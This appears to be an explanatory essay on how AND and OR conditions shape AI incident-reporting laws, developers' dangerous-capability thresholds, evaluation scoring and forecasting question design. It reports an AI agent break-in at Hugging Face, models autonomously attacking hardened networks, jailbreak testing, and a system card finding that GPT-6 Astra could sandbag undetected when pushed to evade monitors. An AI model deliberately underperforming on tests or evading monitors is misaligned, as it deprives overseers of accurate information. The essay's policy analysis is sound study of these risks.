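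New York's RAISE Act shows how much a few extra ANDs can matter. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, an incident counted if it caused mass harm, OR if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of such harm AND belonged to one of four broad types. One type was a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and another was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The break-in fits both types, and OpenAI's description of it as a warning shot would make the evidence of increased risk hard to deny. Later amendments brought the act close to California's wording, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't cover the break-in.

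The European Union's AI Act uses a looser OR. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report a serious incident without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

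The break-in might qualify through harm to property, or through fundamental rights if the agents obtained personal data. Hugging Face is hard to call critical infrastructure, and the word "irreversible" would exclude most attacks on it anyway. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the event better. It sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if nobody is injured. The EU rules may not cover a model under test, since the legal duties apply to models on the European market.

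Under the cost rule, California's bar seems too high for a reporting duty. Suppose a needless report costs $100,000 in staff time and embarrassment, while failing to report a real warning costs the public $100 million. Reporting would be worthwhile whenever the incident has more than a 0.1% chance of being a real warning. Requiring that somebody has already been hurt would make more sense for an expensive response, such as forcing a company to withdraw a model.

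Too many reports could bury the important ones, which would make each false alarm more harmful, but a state office could sort a few hundred short reports a year into those that need attention and those that don't. For comparison, the nuclear warning staff handled about seven conferences a day.

A company can still face consequences when an incident doesn't meet the definition. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit four months later can punish a failure, but it is a slow way for the government to learn of one.

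### Should triggers be automatic?

All these rules leave a decision to somebody. The developer, for example, usually has to judge whether an incident showed a "materially" greater risk, and also faces the consequences of saying yes. This conflict of interest is the best argument for automatic triggers. If everyone agrees in advance what will happen when a condition is met, a company under pressure has less room to decide that an incident doesn't count.

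Another argument for checklists is speed. Hart and Goldwater thought they would be very useful in a real missile attack, because officers would be under too much pressure to work out a procedure. But they also doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every scenario. On June 3, 1980, human judgment stopped a false alarm that the automatic part of the system had produced.

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. It argues that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks expected to last for years, the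 report notes, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

That history can support the opposite conclusion. Governments hadn't promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so their inaction is unsurprising. It shows that milestones without commitments are easy to ignore, but not whether commitments would have worked better. Still, if governments had committed in 2019 to drastic action when a model passed such an exam, they would probably regret it now, because the exam turned out to be a poor measure of danger.

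The harm from each kind of error is also uncertain. Sarma and colleagues warn that the harm from too much precaution is easy to underestimate, because nobody can count the innovations that regulation prevented. If a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for action is a 1% probability of danger. If a false alarm does ten times as much harm as people thought, the threshold should be about 9%. An automatic trigger would stay at 1% until somebody changed it.

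These objections are much stronger against automatic restrictions than against automatic reviews. The bomber crews in 1980 started their engines as soon as a warning appeared, but sending them to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. A false alarm used some fuel and kept the crews up at night. Despite their warning about trip wires, Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for *reassessing* plans. Their two examples are AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves and more than half of AI research being substantially automated.

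Either event would be enough to trigger a review, which is appropriate for such a modest response. But outsiders can't easily measure how much of a company's research is automated. Sarma and colleagues say the leading laboratories are best placed to track it and may be reluctant to share the figures, so a company could pass the 50% mark without anyone outside knowing a review was due.

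## Dangerous-capability thresholds

Most legal triggers for AI incidents require that harm has already occurred. Leading AI developers each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds that apply earlier, when a model becomes able to cause harm. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had met one of their most serious thresholds, and both of those thresholds contain an OR.

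### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Under the version that took effect in July, the company can meet it in either of two ways:

1. Its models could fully replace its research scientists AND its research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
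2. The company observes OR expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, AND research automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to even more acceleration.

"Doubling" here means making two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as fast doesn't necessarily achieve that. The new pace must also be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. A pace that is double the higher baseline is also at least double the lower one, so joining the two conditions with AND is harmless.

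OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of these:

1. find AND exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention;
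2. devise AND carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

A hardened system is one whose owners have strengthened its defenses. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026 and applied it to new models that autumn.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers similar topics. All three companies have thresholds for AI research that mention both what a model can do and how fast progress has become.

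| Company | Ability | Speed-up | How they combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers at up to five times the cost | Double, observed or expected | OR |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Works as a superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | OR |
| Google DeepMind | Automates the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost | Substantial, and already under way | Two separate thresholds |

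OpenAI calls its first condition a leading indicator and its second a lagging one. OR works well for this pair because the lagging condition matters mainly if the company fails to notice the leading one. Google DeepMind's wording is ambiguous. Automating the work of "any team" could mean being able to replace every team (an AND over all the teams) or at least one team (an OR). The company probably meant the first, but the second would be much easier to meet.

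Some conditions apply before a company writes a threshold. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to harm, the company can measure the ability involved, the harm would be severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement criterion is administrative, since a serious danger can be hard to measure. In 2025, OpenAI moved autonomous replication, the subject of the ARC Evals question, to a lower tier because it thought its account of the threat wasn't mature enough.

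Outside experts also write thresholds with long ANDs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold that AI agents cross if they can improve to catastrophic capabilities AND do so rapidly (within about a year) AND with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run AND with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Clymer and colleagues worry that thieves, or the AI itself, could take a copy of the software and keep improving it. The last two conditions make sense for that danger, because a thief would have little computing power and few experts. But they also worry that AI could improve too fast for governments to react, and a large company with a thousand experts and enormous data centers could cause that without crossing the threshold. They call their thresholds "communication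 tools, not triggers for action", so this gap matters less than it would in a company's policy.

### The tests and the decision

A threshold's wording doesn't specify how to check whether a model has reached it. No single test can establish that a model could break into "many" hardened systems, so companies run several tests and then make a judgment.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it decided in advance would suggest a dangerous ability. It can follow these with slower investigations, such as experts trying to misuse the model. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, so the tests don't combine by AND or OR. A forecasting question about whether OpenAI will rate a model Critical by some date therefore has an unwritten condition that the leadership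 agrees.

Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It said it stopped because such tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often. Since then it has relied on arguments that draw on all the evidence, which can be subjective. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

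### Ruling a danger out

Many of the feared harms take several steps. If a harm requires every step, developers only need to show that a model can't do one of them to conclude that it can't cause the harm by itself, however good it is at everything else.

The argument fails if an attacker can skip the step or get it done another way. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of completing each of four steps but no chance of completing the fifth. With a partner who has a 50% chance of doing the fifth step, the chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or 33%. Each step is an OR, because the model, a person or another tool could do it, or the attacker could find a route that avoids it. The whole attack is an AND of these ORs, so a developer who wants to rule it out has to show that there is at least one step for which every option fails.

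Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI's model found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code. The testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a complete attack would also have needed a sandbox escape. The missing step did not prove the model was safe, because an attacker might have bought or borrowed an escape, and in OpenAI's own tests Astra built a full browser attack that included one.

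People also supply missing steps in more ordinary ways. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold for cybersecurity depends on "automating" attacks, although AI could make human hackers far more effective long before it automates their work. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids this mistake. It assumes a well-resourced team and depends on whether that team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

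A model can also fail a test of a step that it could do in practice. Suppose a harm has five steps, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a dangerous model. If one failure is enough to declare the model safe, there is a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of declaring it safe by mistake. OpenAI therefore treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model may also deliberately do badly, which is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. A decision to rule out a harm should rest on a step that the model fails clearly and repeatedly on several different tests.

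A correct finding that a model falls below a dangerous-capability threshold can quickly become outdated. If an attack has 32 independent steps, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing the whole attack from about 3% to about 72%.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports both complete attacks and average steps completed for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it completed 16 steps on average. Counting only complete attacks would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that completed no steps.

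Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts reached all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step, it would almost never have finished. It seems to have got stuck at particular steps, and a developer relying on a rule-out would want to watch those.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do real laboratory work. They randomly gave 77 of 153 novices access to AI models from mid-2025, while the other 76 relied on the internet. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which group was which. The main endpoint was an AND condition that required a participant to complete every task in a core set.

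| Result | With AI | Internet only | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every core task completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1 point (−9 to +6) |
| Task with the most notable difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | +14 points (−2 to +29) |

The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated from the percentages and group sizes. On the main endpoint, the groups differed by one person (four against five). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It also estimated an 81% to 96% chance, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further through the intermediate steps.

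With the combined endpoint, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI had more than tripled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 22%.

A hypothetical example shows how much information an AND condition can lose. Suppose the endpoint requires three independent tasks, and AI raises the success rate on each from 40% to 50%. The share of people who complete all three then nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. With groups of this size, comparing completion rates has about a 25% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing one task alone has about a 24% chance, while pooling the results of all three has a 58% chance. The advantage of pooling would be smaller in practice, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

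However, the separate results could be noise. If AI made no difference, and each task were equally likely to favor either group, at least four of five would favor the AI group 19% of the time. The 14-point difference is also the most striking of five, and a difference that large is more likely to appear by chance among five tasks than in one. The pooled interval includes 1, the value that corresponds to no effect.

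These models most likely gave novices a small advantage. The trial makes a threefold improvement on a typical task look unlikely, but it can't distinguish a useful boost from none. It is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Completing every step is the right outcome for a threshold, since an attacker who finishes four steps out of five has nothing. But only nine people completed every step, so that outcome is a poor measure of whether AI made a difference.

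### Anthropic's research threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic would not yet have met the threshold.

Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

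This apparent doubling doesn't quite match the policy's threshold, which concerns AI capabilities in aggregate. METR's estimate covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and AI may improve faster on these than on vaguer work. The baselines also differ. Anthropic's excludes periods when AI contributed significantly to research, and AI was probably already helping by 2025. If so, METR used a faster baseline than the policy requires, which makes a doubling more impressive.

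METR's evidence supports the condition about automation and partly supports an observed doubling. Outsiders can't assess this much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the rule had counted only observations, whether the threshold was met might have depended on a dispute over which tasks to include. Because the rule said "observed OR expected", Anthropic could act without settling that dispute. The company also said which part of the OR it had met, so the public lost less information than if the company had only answered yes.

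The policy sets no deadline for the expectation route, so a company that expects a doubling within six months and one that expects it in ten years could both claim to have met the condition. Outsiders also can't check an expectation, at least until the predicted date has passed.

Anthropic has revised this threshold more than once and says that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases in which AI makes research much faster but other problems slow it down by the same amount, because the overall pace would be unchanged and might stay that way. A laboratory could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers and still not meet the threshold, unless the AI could replace its entire research staff.

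The consequences of a yes also have conditions. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models AND the company has redacted it significantly. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold because of what it expects from future models, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. The policy's strongest commitment is to delay development until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained. This applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model AND has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, a condition that will rarely hold in a close race.

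### The two models that OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI acted on its threshold before it was sure that a model had reached it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened security, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and paused any work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

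On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built a complete attack on a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

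OpenAI didn't say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met. The public evidence mostly concerns the first, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. But that condition specifies flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes only a few targets in any detail. OpenAI's summary also leaves out the severity levels and replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but going by the public evidence alone, Astra was very close to the first condition or slightly past it.

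Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges using real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular tested different systems and may have used the word "hardened" differently, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. But a rating can depend heavily on what "hardened" means, and the term is undefined.

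The best public evidence for the second condition came in December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model that OpenAI also rated Critical, succeeded in all 12, while Sol never succeeded.

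These models attacked a hardened network from start to finish without human help, using routes the testers hadn't put there. AISI thinks the result supports the Critical rating for both models. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be alarming.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards doesn't undermine a capability rating, because an attacker might find a way around them. The lack of defenders is a stronger objection, because a real "hardened target" may well have a security team.

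The OR made the rating robust, because doubts about one condition don't matter if the other holds. It also made the rating less informative, because a hospital's IT staff can't tell from "Critical" which kind of threat to prepare for. A model that finds unknown flaws is a problem mainly for the companies that have to fix the software, while a model that can work its way through a whole network is a more immediate problem for everyone who runs a network.

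### Does OR trigger safeguards too early?

One objection to OR rules is that they impose burdensome safeguards even when only the weakest condition is met. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers. The company also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI took these measures partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, not only because of the threshold. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending their own networks.

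Anthropic's history also supports the objection. Its first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024, the company had decided that the abilities it had described didn't justify those safeguards, and turned the trigger into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. If a model had met the original condition, Anthropic would have added safeguards that it later considered unnecessary.

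But if OpenAI had joined the two Critical conditions with AND, it might have released Astra in September with the safeguards for a High model, then learned in December that the model could break into a hardened network unaided. The objection to OR is strongest when the response is drastic. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which would be very expensive if the alarm were false. The objection is much weaker against OpenAI's response on August 7, when "we can't rule it out" led to closer monitoring, a partial pause and more tests. Under the cost rule for alarms, an OR can reasonably trigger these milder steps. A longer halt should require better evidence, though not necessarily evidence for both conditions.

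### Any try or every try

AI models don't perform the same way every time, so testers also have to choose how many tries a model gets and how many must succeed. If each try is independent and has a probability p of success, then over k tries

any-try score = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

every-try score = pᵏ

A test that counts a model as capable if it succeeds on at least one try applies an OR over the tries, while a test that requires success on every try applies an AND. With ten tries, the same model can score very high on the first test and very low on the second.

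| Success on one try | At least once in ten | All ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 35% |
| 99% | 100% | 90% |

Irregular gave Astra ten long attack scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) demonstrated the opposite effect. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That is about what five independent tries at 97% would give (0.97⁵). The stricter rule would have made no difference if the models had always failed the same few questions, so their mistakes must have been spread over many questions that they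 could usually answer.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. For most danger tests, the best performance is what matters, because an attacker who fails 19 times can still steal the data on the next try. Any-try scoring is therefore the better choice when tries are cheap, failures have no consequences, and the attacker can tell when a try has worked. Thesis9 puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy at about $50, so many criminals could afford a hundred runs.

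The number of tries should still be realistic. A model with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The 63% figure is a reasonable measure of risk for an attack that somebody could attempt 100 times, but a poor measure of ability on a multiple-choice exam, where enough guesses will always produce a right answer. Testers who report whether any try succeeded should also report the single-try success rate and the number of tries.

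If the first failure would alert a security team, the attacker may get only one try, so the single-try rate is more relevant. Zero Energy had no defenders, so its results can't show how often a model would succeed before somebody noticed.

Every-try scoring is right for safeguards, because a defense has to work against every attack. OpenAI uses it to score Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Given n attacks, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. A model that resists each attack 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of resisting 100 independent attacks, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

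Consistency also matters for thresholds about replacing people. A company can't hand its research over to models that do brilliant work on one try and make an elementary mistake on the next, unless something reliable catches the mistakes. Someone who used any-try scores would probably conclude too soon that AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, but with every-try scores they would recognize too late that AI could break into a network.

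## Designs that keep the separate conditions visible

Keeping the conditions separate adds work. Someone has to settle each condition, so six conditions take about twice as much work as three. Forecasters may also have to say in advance what each combination of answers would mean, and the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. The table compares six designs for a question with n conditions.

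| Design | What forecasters are asked | What readers see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions plus the joint event | The chance of each condition, and of all together | n + 1 forecasts, then n + 1 answers | Leaves gaps when n is 3 or more |
| Chain of conditional questions | The chance of each condition if the earlier ones hold | A branching tree | Nobody may ever score the later forecasts |
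| Full grid | The chance of each combination, and the risk if it happens | 2ⁿ scenarios | Doubles with each condition |
| Weighted score | How much each answer would change the odds of U | A running total | Misleading if the conditions overlap |
| Numerical quantity | A range for something like a death toll | A spread of forecasts, then a number | Needs something people can measure |
| Bundled question with a checklist | The chance of the bundle | Yes or no, plus which conditions held | Somebody must judge every condition |

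### Separate questions and chains

The simplest change is to ask about each condition and then about all of them together. Suppose forecasters give condition A a 30% chance, condition B a 40% chance, and both a 20% chance. That leaves 10% for A alone, 20% for B alone and 50% for neither. Without the joint question, a reader who assumed independence would put the chance of both at 12%.

With three conditions, forecasts for each one and for all three together don't settle how likely it is that exactly two hold. If each condition has a 50% chance and all three together have a 20% chance, the chance that exactly two hold could be anywhere from 10% to 45%. Question writers can narrow this range by also asking about pairs. The uncertainty affects only the forecasts, because once the questions resolve, the separate answers show which conditions were met.

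A chain works through the conditions in order:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This design suits conditions that make sense only if the earlier ones hold. CX50, the conditional trees question about AI killing more than a million people, is a good example, because nobody can judge the world's response to a disaster that hasn't happened. A 6% forecast for CX50 could mean an 8% chance of an unintended disaster and a 75% chance of a poor response to it, or a 60% chance of a disaster and a 10% chance of a poor response. A government would want to prepare very differently for these two cases.

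Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks only about the last condition, whether the policy response would be insufficient. The combined forecast of 23 people was 75%. For each of four indicators, McCaslin and colleagues also posted a pair of questions on the platform, asking for the chance of extinction after a yes and after a no.

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* splits disasters by the quality of the response. It put the chance of extinction at 66% after a disaster with an insufficient response, and 4% after one with a sufficient response. Only two people had traded, so the figures are very weak evidence. But if the real difference were anything like this, CX50 would hide part of it, because the answer is "no" both when a disaster is followed by a good response and when there is no disaster.

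The drawback of a chain is that most of it may never be tested. A forecaster who gives the disaster a 10% chance should expect a 90% chance that their forecast of the response will never be scored. People also find conditional forecasts difficult. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers, and that there is little experimental evidence on how to elicit such forecasts well.

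People may not agree on which conditions are separate. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" may treat two questions about governments as nearly the same, while someone else considers both essential. It suggests having people who disagree forecast on each other's chains of conditions.

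### Sixteen scenarios

A full grid covers every combination of outcomes and is manageable with two uncertainties. In a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, Metaculus used two uncertainties to describe four possible worlds in 2030. The first combined how fast AI would take off with whether one power or several would lead. The second was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete. Experts then named developments that could lead to each world.

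McCaslin and colleagues tried a larger grid in early 2024, using four of the questions that the superforecasters had rated most informative:

- CX30, on AI shutting people out of administrative life;
- CQ30, on cheap extinction-level pathogens;
- CX50;
- ZA50, on developers shutting down a power-seeking AI.

Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations of answers. Seven superforecasters each gave 32 numbers: the probability of each combination and the risk of extinction if that combination happened. They worked in a spreadsheet that contained their earlier answers. The 16 probabilities had to add up to 100%, and the spreadsheet showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied.

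If all four answers were yes, the group's risk estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If all four were no, it would be 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3%. Of the 16 scenarios, an AND question about the four events would give a "no" in 15, including those with three alarming answers, and an OR question would give a "yes" in 15.

The starting estimate in this survey was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey of July 2023. Two people raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the other five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to events between the surveys or to thinking through the scenarios. If it was the latter, filling in a grid can change a forecast before any answer is known, although we can't tell whether the new forecast is better.

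These changes add only 0.5 percentage points to the seven people's average, so they don't explain the whole increase. Most of the rest seems to come from how the researchers calculated the total. They averaged the scenarios' probabilities and their risks separately, then multiplied the averages, which gives a different total from averaging each person's overall estimate. The person at 4.2% also accounts for at least three-quarters of the seven people's combined risk, so the group's multipliers may largely reflect one person's views.

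The work grows quickly with each added condition. The main survey allowed about 20 minutes per question. At that rate, 16 scenarios would take more than five hours, and the 1,024 scenarios for ten conditions would take 341 hours. Scenarios should go faster than new questions because much of the research overlaps, but even at one minute each, ten conditions would take 17 hours. These superforecasters were also unusually well prepared, because they had taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate on AI risk.

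Reading a grid takes effort too. McCaslin and colleagues reduced their main diagram to two questions to keep it legible, and put the full tree in a separate file.

### Scores, quantities and checklists

A weighted score avoids the doubling by giving each answer a fixed weight. The weight is the logarithm of that answer's likelihood ratio, which a forecaster can work out from ordinary survey answers:

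weight of an answer = log₂(odds of U after the answer / odds of U now)

For the superforecaster who expected a yes on CX30 to raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%, a yes has a weight of +6.8 and a no has a weight of −1.0. To combine several conditions, we add their weights to the logarithm of the starting odds, so ten conditions require only 20 weights, one for each yes and one for each no.

This gives the right answer if the conditions are independent given U. Otherwise, the score can count the same evidence twice. Readers should also see how much each condition adds to the score, because one strong warning and several weak ones can produce the same total.

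Removing the cutoff is the better solution for some conditions. CX50 has the same answer whether AI kills nobody or 900,000 people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Many of the disasters that forecasters expect could therefore fall far below CX50's cutoff. A question about the death toll would distinguish them, and anyone could still work out the answer for a cutoff of 50, a million or anything between.

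The same approach works for dates. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* offers a series of dates by which AI might first cause a million deaths. The options add up to a 36% chance by 2050, with 22% on "never". Only eight people had traded, so the market is useful mainly as an example of the design. Numerical questions also need a good measure. People can count deaths, but deciding how many of them AI caused may take a panel, and "politicians aren't paying attention" has no natural unit.

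The design that takes the least extra work keeps the bundled question and adds a checklist. Forecasters still give one probability, but whoever resolves the question reports which conditions held and when. That gives readers the same information as separate answers. Someone resolving an AND question can normally stop at the first failed condition, so the extra work is judging the rest. The report should be updated as events happen. If a serious AI accident meets the first condition in 2031, readers of a question with a 2050 deadline shouldn't have to wait 19 years to find out. The forecast remains hard to interpret, because a fall from 10% to 5% could reflect news about any of the conditions.

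### Can AI do the extra work?

McCaslin and colleagues consider high labor costs a main limitation of their method and suggest using language models to help. Bosse and colleagues show how much such models could help. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, and AI agents then removed duplicates and weaker questions, leaving 1,499. Expert forecasters reviewed 149 of those. They accepted about three-quarters, judged 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as flawed.

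The researchers also tested whether breaking a question into parts improves forecasts. For 500 of the questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions whose answers should help predict the answer to the main one. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. The average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

The improvement is probably real but may not be due to the subquestions. The forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of random resamples, but the two scores' 95% intervals overlap. The agents researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, so they could have found newer information. They also did more research in total, and there was no comparison with an equal amount of ordinary research.

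One component of the Brier score measures calibration, or how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and another measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but separation got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. The gain therefore came entirely from better calibration. This is useful, but we would expect separation to improve if the subquestions had mainly supplied new evidence about which events would happen.

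A little evidence suggests that AI can also choose good indicators. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a 2023 conference session where participants rated indicators without knowing who had written them. On average, they found those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those from people, but the test was very small.

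Using AI forecasts largely removes the objection that a grid takes too long to fill in, but it doesn't make the numbers trustworthy. Only one of the 1,024 scenarios can happen, so nobody can ever check the risk estimates for the other 1,023. Bosse and colleagues also used questions that resolved within about three months and left conditional questions to future work, so their results provide little evidence about an AI's ability to judge extinction risk after an unprecedented disaster in 2045.

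Deciding whether the conditions have been met also still takes work. A human expert who checked 100 of the automated resolutions spent an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance, and CX50 needs panels to judge intentions and the world's response. It would be sensible to have AI fill in a large grid and look for combinations where the risk changes sharply, then ask people about only those combinations.

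### The case for one question

A single number is easier to remember and report than a tree with 16 branches, which an official may not read. An official who hears that the chance of an AI disaster with a failed response has risen from 6% to 12% knows that something is wrong.

Splitting a question also divides forecasters' attention. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even an informative question is of limited use if forecasters won't engage with it. The Manifold market with eight conditional options had attracted two traders. Someone who wants to insure against the combined event needs a price for that event, which the prices of the parts don't determine.

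The strongest argument for combining conditions is that a company has little room to argue afterwards if it has promised to pause when a particular combination holds. If it instead publishes ten separate results and promises only to consider them, it can emphasize the reassuring ones.

These are good reasons to ask a combined question, but not to withhold the result for each condition. A company can commit to acting on the combined result and still publish the separate ones, as in the checklist design. People could then also judge whether the rule was a good one. They might find, for example, that two of its three conditions had held for years and that the third had turned out not to matter.

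### Rewriting CX50

CX50 combines a death toll with two panels' judgments, one on whether anyone intended the deaths and one on the world's response. A rewrite could ask:

1. Before 2050, what is the largest number of deaths that AI causes in one incident or related series within a year?
2. If the number is above 1 million, did the people nominally in control intend the deaths?
3. Two years after the disaster, by what percentage has the world's response changed the chance of a similar one in the next three years?
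4. Is the answer to the original CX50 yes?

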